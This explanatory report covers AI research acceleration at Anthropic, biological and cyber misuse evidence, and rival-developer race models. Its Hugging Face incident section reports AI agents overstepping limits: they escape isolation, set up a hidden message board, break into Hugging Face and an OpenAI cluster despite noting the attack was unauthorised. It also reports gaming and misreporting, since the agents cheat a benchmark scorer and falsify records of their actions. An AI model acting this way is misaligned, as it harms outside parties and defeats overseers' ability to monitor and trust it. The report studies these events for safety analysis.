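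The estimate could be too high if the code is of poor quality. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to a similar degree, eight times as much code amounts to only about 4.4 times as much, and Kwa's more cautious model then gives a gain in researchers' output of 1.8x to 2.1x. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

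That trial used to be among the best evidence for doubting that AI helped programmers at all. The developers in it thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Engineers and researchers whom METR later surveyed reported gains of around 2x, and METR could no longer run a proper trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys, because its developers were so wrong about how AI had affected their speed.

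*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, questions the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Taken literally, that gain would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

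Getting from researchers' output to a research speed-up takes one more step, because progress depends on compute as well. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research pace = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (gain in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, a 2.8x gain in labour speeds up research by 1.8x, and doubling the pace of research would take a gain of about 3.5x. Kwa thought that would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding, and guessed that it could happen within a year or so.

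But compute is also growing. Kwa assumes that it triples every year, which by this formula makes research another 1.6 times as fast each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two. So a company's progress could become much faster even if AI's help alone less than doubled its pace.

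### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of this is inferred from the outside. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 people there. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute by area, staff numbers, and the company's spending on running AI agents. They could not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic turned down a few of their requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

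Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3x or 3x. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

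The main figure behind this judgement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The real uncertainty is wider, because the interval covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

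Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7x in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

According to Brinsa, newer internal models led METR to consider a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible than a one-time jump. This weakens what had been a good sceptical argument. Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in the spring, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might simply be a bigger model than its predecessors. If so, progress would fall back towards its old pace once Anthropic's compute returned to trend. The public models alone are still consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

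A lasting speedup in AI progress doesn't by itself show that there is a runaway loop. When Epoch AI fitted different curves to public data, two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, predicted best on three of its four measures. A loop that kept reinforcing itself would eventually make the line curve upwards. METR found hints that some growth rates had risen again recently, but the public can't check them.

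### How much of it was AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. METR's staff attribute about 80% of the acceleration in October to the use of AI, though they call this figure subjective. They think other causes mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

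If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised it by about 1.8x. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji votes to report that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the other evidence unless something other than staff time is limiting the company's progress. More believably, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

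If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, METR's estimate implies that algorithmic progress speeds up more than AI progress overall. In the last section's figures, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. Doubling that pace would mean multiplying effective compute by 15 twice in a year, or 225x. Compute would still contribute 5x, so algorithms would have to contribute 45x, which is about three and a half years of progress at their old pace. At the low end of METR's range, an overall acceleration of 1.3x, algorithms would need to contribute only about 7x a year, or 1.7 years of progress at their old pace.

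This is rough, since it applies industry-wide figures to one company and assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The result depends heavily on where the true speed-up falls in METR's range. An elasticity of 0.5, with its ceiling of 2, is already too low if AI has made algorithmic research about three times as fast, but that ceiling could still hold if the true figure is 1.3x. The index may also overstate progress, for instance because Anthropic has trained its models hard on the kinds of task the index measures. Forecasting AI Futures raised a similar worry about Mythos Preview, suggesting that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for outside ones.

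METR shares some of this concern. The index covers tasks whose answers a computer or grader can check, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to check. The comparison may also exaggerate the past year's progress, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 could have been unusually slow. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure, especially if models learn to hide misbehaviour.

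METR's staff also looked for bottlenecks. They found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously slow Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, and saw no sign of strongly diminishing returns. In terms of the formulas, neither a high *d* nor a low *s* seems to be slowing progress much yet. But they said their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more information, and that they were not confident in it.

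AI is speeding up AI research, but people still run it and do the most important parts. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it will soon do more by itself. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

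### What the critics say

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that readers so have to take much of the report on trust. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves rather than their employers, were sceptical. According to Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, the sceptics complained that the public report lacked empirical rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities.

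Ball accepts the finding but disputes how people have interpreted it. He works at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and uses AI for research in the same way, though he writes that his views are his own. He distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor. Weak recursion includes iron tools helping smiths make more iron and railways carrying the materials for new railways. Ball thinks METR has good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, because people presumably still specify the "well-specified tasks".

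He also argues that compute could still explain the progress even if training compute doesn't. Anthropic's AI assistants run on chips too, and every frontier company has enormously increased the computing power it uses to run models since METR's baseline period. This is right, and it qualifies the idea that AI has replaced money as the source of progress. If Anthropic's research is faster because it runs far more AI labour on far more chips, the speed-up could fade when the supply of chips tightens.

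The distinction between weak and strong recursion is less reassuring about how soon dangerous AI could be built. Ball writes that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far, and could make the best systems significantly riskier in fields such as biomedicine and chemical design. A model that can help design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether people or AI directed its development. Strong recursion would affect whether anyone could follow what was happening and how quickly they could step in.

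### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risk, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, include a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company calls this "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" and has used a doubling of its own overall pace of progress as the benchmark.

METR had already found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk, and its argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. In April, Anthropic had described the effect of Mythos Preview as "well short" of a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

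By August Anthropic was much closer to a twofold speedup. Its public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

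These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be scientifically meaningful, but a company's obligations can depend on which side of a threshold it falls. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

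The clearest admission came a few days before METR published, when Anthropic amended the filing for its planned share offering to say that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic already meets it. METR's central estimates, a total acceleration of 2x with 80% of it due to AI, are consistent with either view because they imply slightly less than a doubling from AI alone. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

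### Forecasts of when AI could do the research alone

Doubling the pace of progress shortens any wait that depends on it. In the last section's example, a thousandfold gain in effective compute took 2.6 years at the old rate. It takes 15 months at twice that rate, and about 24 months at 1.3x or 10 months at 3x, the ends of METR's range. If the pace doubled again over the next year, the gain would take about 11 months. These figures assume that nobody chooses to slow down.

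Most published dates are for when AI research will be automated, which could happen before or after a model helps someone build a weapon. The earliest dates come from extending recent trends. Benjamin Todd, in a post that thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, less than a year away. He judges that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

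Both extrapolations assume that the trend continues, so neither allows for a deliberate slowdown. thezvi says so explicitly and adds that governments could stop the companies, the companies could stop themselves, a bottleneck might appear, or the estimates might be wrong.

OpenAI's target date is slightly later. The company says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI could reach that goal while people still chose its research priorities, so the goal doesn't require full recursive self-improvement. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which could mean 2028 or the early 2030s. Both companies gain from seeming close to a breakthrough,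 but they also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't.

The slower case mainly gives a reason to doubt the other cases, rather than a date. Ball sees AI-assisted research growing quickly but almost no sign of AI-directed research. If he is right, we can't predict when AI-directed research will begin by extrapolating the growth of AI-assisted research.

Recent forecasts have mostly erred by predicting slower progress than occurred. Greenblatt's estimate for this year was far below METR's central figure, and METR's own staff were surprised. This is a reason to take the 2027 dates more seriously than their crude method alone would justify, but the record is short and covers only one company, and the evidence behind METR's figure is mostly secret.

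Extrapolating AI's share of research also obscures how much the last tasks left to people limit the speedup. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people still have to do the remaining 10%, research labour becomes ten times as productive. With compute fixed, the earlier table puts the resulting gain in research output at between 1.8x and 3.2x. The number of chips becomes the main limit on labour only when AI takes over the last tenth. That tenth probably includes deciding which questions are worth a large experiment, which is one of the least well-specified tasks in research.

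## From a capable model to a catastrophe

Faster research may bring a highly capable model sooner, but a catastrophe happens only if a person uses the model to cause harm or the model causes harm on its own. Either way, there are obstacles outside the model, and they differ a great deal between biology, hacking and loss of control.

### What a novice still has to do by hand

Reading about how to make a virus is much easier than making one. The work involves keeping living cells free of contamination, noticing when they look unhealthy, and repeating delicate procedures until they succeed. People mostly learn these skills by watching others and practising. They also need a laboratory and the right materials.

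DNA is one of the easier materials to control, because most people who need it order it from specialised companies. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. These checks work only if the company does them, and *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from this year that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

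The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

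Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group seemed better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the work, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They had planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence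 that AI did not have a huge effect in 2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The models caused some of the trouble by often giving people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a manual technique is easier to learn from a video than from text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

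A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the participants had a stocked laboratory and practised the steps separately instead of carrying one project through. But they had at most 156 hours, and an attacker could practise for years.

The models in the trial are also now well out of date. GPT-5, among the newest, arrived only in about the last two weeks of the trial. Newer results show much larger effects, but for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

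AI agents can also do some of this work without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA-order screening, and writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, code written by an OpenAI model ran a robot that correctly assembled DNA. Robots like this could replace some of the manual skill the novices lacked, although someone would still have to obtain one and keep it supplied.

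Trials with newer models have begun. The developer Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either its own model or a Chinese one, Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) concluded that neither gave material help. But the sample was small, one unusual result distorted the comparison, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

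### Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 capability threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached it. It says none of these models has reached CB-2, a higher threshold that concerns novel weapons.

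This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, in which AI barely helped novices to finish. The models are newer than those in the trial. Also, when a company treats a model as having a capability, it is deciding which safeguards to apply, and it can do that without having shown that a real novice could succeed.

Whether a model meets the CB-2 threshold is becoming a closer call. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that CB-2 used to cover AI that can "significantly help" such attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according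 to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but the old wording, read literally, seems to cover Mythos 5 as Anthropic described it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main concern but worries about looking only at that route.

Outsiders have broadly agreed with the result. *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1 and found it unlikely that the model had crossed CB-2.

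The trial and CB-1 provide little evidence about people who already work in laboratories, some of whom may want AI help with dangerous research. WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone applying for scientific funding is presumably not a novice, so lack of hands-on skill would be much less of an obstacle.

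### Breaking into an undefended network

An attack on software faces fewer physical obstacles because it needs no laboratory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them.

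In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. But the later version was also the first model to complete a second range, which involves industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

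A 30% success rate would be enough for a criminal who doesn't mind which company to rob. In ten independent attacks on similar networks, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Real networks are harder to attack, because the ranges leave out most of what protects a company. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Active defenders could make a large difference in a long attack. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps, an attacker who otherwise made no mistakes would succeed only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance were 1% per step, the attacker would succeed 72% of the time. AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is adding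 active defences to its tests.

OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra concerns better-protected targets. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, a level that its *Strengthening cyber resilience* had defined to include models that meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. Seven months later, OpenAI placed Astra at a higher level, Critical, at which a model can attack hardened systems without human guidance.

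Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known security flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

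This is stronger evidence than the ranges provide about whether a model can break in, because companies work hard to protect browsers and operating systems. But these are attacks on software, not on an organisation whose staff are looking for intruders. OpenAI adds the condition that the model must have "the right tools and access".

To kill thousands of people through a computer intrusion, an attacker would probably have to disable services such as hospitals, water or electricity in many places, and keep them disabled while engineers worked to restore them. A billion dollars of damage, one of the thresholds in California's law, is much easier to cause, particularly because an attacker can repeat a successful method against many victims. Defenders who find the flaws first still have to repair them everywhere, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

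### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

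The agents shouldn't have been able to communicate with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had turned a shared piece of software into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The attack gained them nothing, because they had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating and were wrong to expect the scorer to check their method as well.

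Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until the 19th. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

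Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Seven months later, agents had escaped isolation, found unknown flaws in real systems and worked together for days, without anyone directing them. That judgement looks out of date for several of those abilities.

But the agents ran on OpenAI's chips and OpenAI could still stop them, so this was not a lasting loss of control. Many of their runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. To escape for good, a system would need to keep running on machines that its developer can't switch off. A frontier model may need a whole rack of specialised chips, which would be hard to hide, although agents that can steal cloud credentials might be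 able to rent or hijack the computing power.

The incident also provides little evidence about how much harm the agents would have been willing to do. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. An agent that breaks into a company to cheat on a test might still refuse to shut down a hospital. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, wrote that it might be the last one we get. It was a serious failure of containment, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems would pursue mass harm.

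Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and changed its safeguards. It believes the protections it already used for customers would have prevented the attack. It also built a test in which agents could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that imitated the benchmark, while Astra never did. This suggests that training can reduce such behaviour, unless Astra behaved well because it recognised the test.

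### Why it is hard to know whether a model has crossed the line

Many of the tests are now too easy for the models. Only six tasks in AISI's main set of hacking problems would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI therefore can't tell how difficult a problem the model could solve. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research ability no longer register improvements either. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, but it does little to help a company show that the model is below some higher threshold.

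Companies can ask human experts instead, but this is slow and depends on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging how much it helped with chemical weapons. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but *BioTIER* (2026) describes them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and developers had released better models by then.

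A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further into its simulated attacks the more it was allowed to write, right up to the limit of 100 million tokens. In one biology test, Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. An attacker with more money or patience could find a capability the developer missed.

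Models can add to the difficulty by tampering with the evidence, as well as by recognising some tests. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All these cases were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But developers rely on the same kind of record to monitor their models.

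The investigators also had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search missed some tampering that they found later, and they can't rule out that they missed better-hidden cases.

Monitoring can fail because staff don't act on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the message board and probing the company's network. OpenAI's technical report says that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), this was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

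The date a company declares a threshold reached is therefore a poor guide to when its models acquired the capability. A cautious company may declare it early because it can't rule the capability out, while a company with weak tests may declare it late or never. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections related to both of its weapons thresholds while saying that the model had reached only one. It proposes intermediate levels with triggers the company sets before seeing the results, so that partial evidence would lead to action. This would make awkward results harder to explain away, but it wouldn't make the tests more accurate.

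### Which barriers are eroding

Some of the barriers are weaknesses in the models, and these are disappearing fastest. Models produce wrong DNA sequences and stall halfway through attacks, but developers are already trying to fix such faults because their customers, including scientists and programmers, want reliable models. Each new model can remove part of these barriers for everyone who has access to it.

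Refusals and filters can keep working for longer, but only while a developer controls how people use the model. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of the models in the Hugging Face incident. People who run a model on their own computers can leave out the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Safeguards at the leading companies may therefore delay misuse only until an open-source developer catches up.

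The barriers outside the model are weakening more slowly, and people can restore some of them. AI can already do some of the work of getting past DNA-order screening, but governments could require better screening. Companies can watch their networks more closely and fix flaws sooner. Laboratory robots may reduce the need for skilled lab workers. The need for materials and a working laboratory seems likely to remain a barrier for longer, because a model can't supply either, though it might help someone plan how to get them.

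On this evidence, a catastrophic cyberattack could come well before a novice makes a biological weapon. Existing models may already be capable enough for such an attack, depending on how well real defences hold up. Unlike a novice, a well-funded group with trained biologists may already have the laboratory, materials and practical skill to make a biological weapon. It lacks rare expertise, which is what a better model is most likely to provide.

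## Why rival developers race

A developer that waits gives its rivals time to catch up. How much this matters depends on the developer's lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the capability the developer has today.

### How close the rivals are

The leading American developers are only a few months apart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. Frontier scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, so the gap is nearly 5 points, about a quarter of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

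Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the last two figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI can score only models that outsiders can test, while Amodei also knows what Anthropic has not released. A developer that is behind can also train its model to do well on benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Amodei has a reason to favour the longer estimate, because he has called for developers to slow down, and a slowdown is easier to defend if China is well behind.

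A lead of a given number of months matters more when progress is faster. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. A rival whose own research hasn't sped up would need more than three months to catch up to where Anthropic is now.

### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a developer to catch up is to read published research. Papers and downloadable models show rivals which methods work, and just knowing that a result is possible stops them from giving up on it too early. The leading companies now publish little about their training runs, but researchers change employers. Even if a contract forbids them to take documents, they still remember things that rarely appear in papers, such as which expensive experiments failed.

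A follower can distil a stronger model without any leak. It pays for access, sends the model a huge number of problems, and trains its own model to predict the answers. A developer using reinforcement learning may have to generate hundreds of failed attempts to get one good solution to a hard problem, whereas a follower can buy the solution. The follower still needs a decent base model and plenty of chips, and its copy may be weak on kinds of problems the follower didn't send. The front-runner can hide its model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts, or keep the model internal so that outsiders have no answers to train on.

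Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training. A thief could copy Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights in 67 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would still need a rack of specialised chips to run the model, and would not get the code, data and experience that went into making it. But a stolen copy comes without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a theft could immediately give someone else a dangerous model. Keeping thieves out is hard. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, although they were already running on the company's computers.

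If rivals will soon match whatever the leading developer builds, the leader gains less by being first, but it also has little time to work on safety before one of them catches up.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model of this pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be.

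- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

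Take two teams that know nothing about either team's capability. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. Now one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. It will win some races that it would have lost narrowly, and the chance of such a race is *ε*/*µ*. In those races its expected payoff rises from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, a gain of *es*. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. It will keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

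*es*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or zero if *µ* is at least 2*e*. When *µ* is 1, the largest possible lead in skill helps a team as much as abandoning every precaution. If *e* is also 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams minded losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), they would take full precautions.

Suppose instead that both teams can see each other's capability, and the stronger one is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its safety to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. If it did, it would expect *s* − Δ, and if it let the leader win it would expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can keep the weaker team from trying by choosing

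*s* = Δ/*e*

up to the maximum of 1. The leader's safety is thus proportional to its lead. If the leader is only 0.2 ahead and *e* is 1, it will accept an 80% chance of disaster.

Working through the formulas for *e* = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and importance of skill | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
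| 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a particular reason to cut corners. A team that knows neither has to choose one level of safety for every situation. But full information isn't always the most dangerous case. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, but 78% if each knows only its own.

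Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

This model explains why close rivals might skimp on safety, but it doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner racing would produce a dangerous system. Its teams also choose only once, whereas real companies can watch a rival and respond, which makes restraint possible.

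### When a shared danger can slow a race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like, from a complete pause (0) to racing (1). Safety research advances as well, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. As long as the more advanced firm's capability is no further along than safety, there is no danger. Beyond that point, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, each firm earns

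exp(*αA* − *βB*)

where *A* is its own capability and *B* its rival's. The firm gains from its own progress at rate *α* and loses from its rival's at the smaller rate *β*.

In the simplest version, the yearly risk is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety research, each loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in yearly profit growth, because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss from its own. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Comparing the risk with these two losses gives three cases.

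- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms race. The danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown.
- If *λ* is between the two costs, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm does best by matching the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing can't last, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

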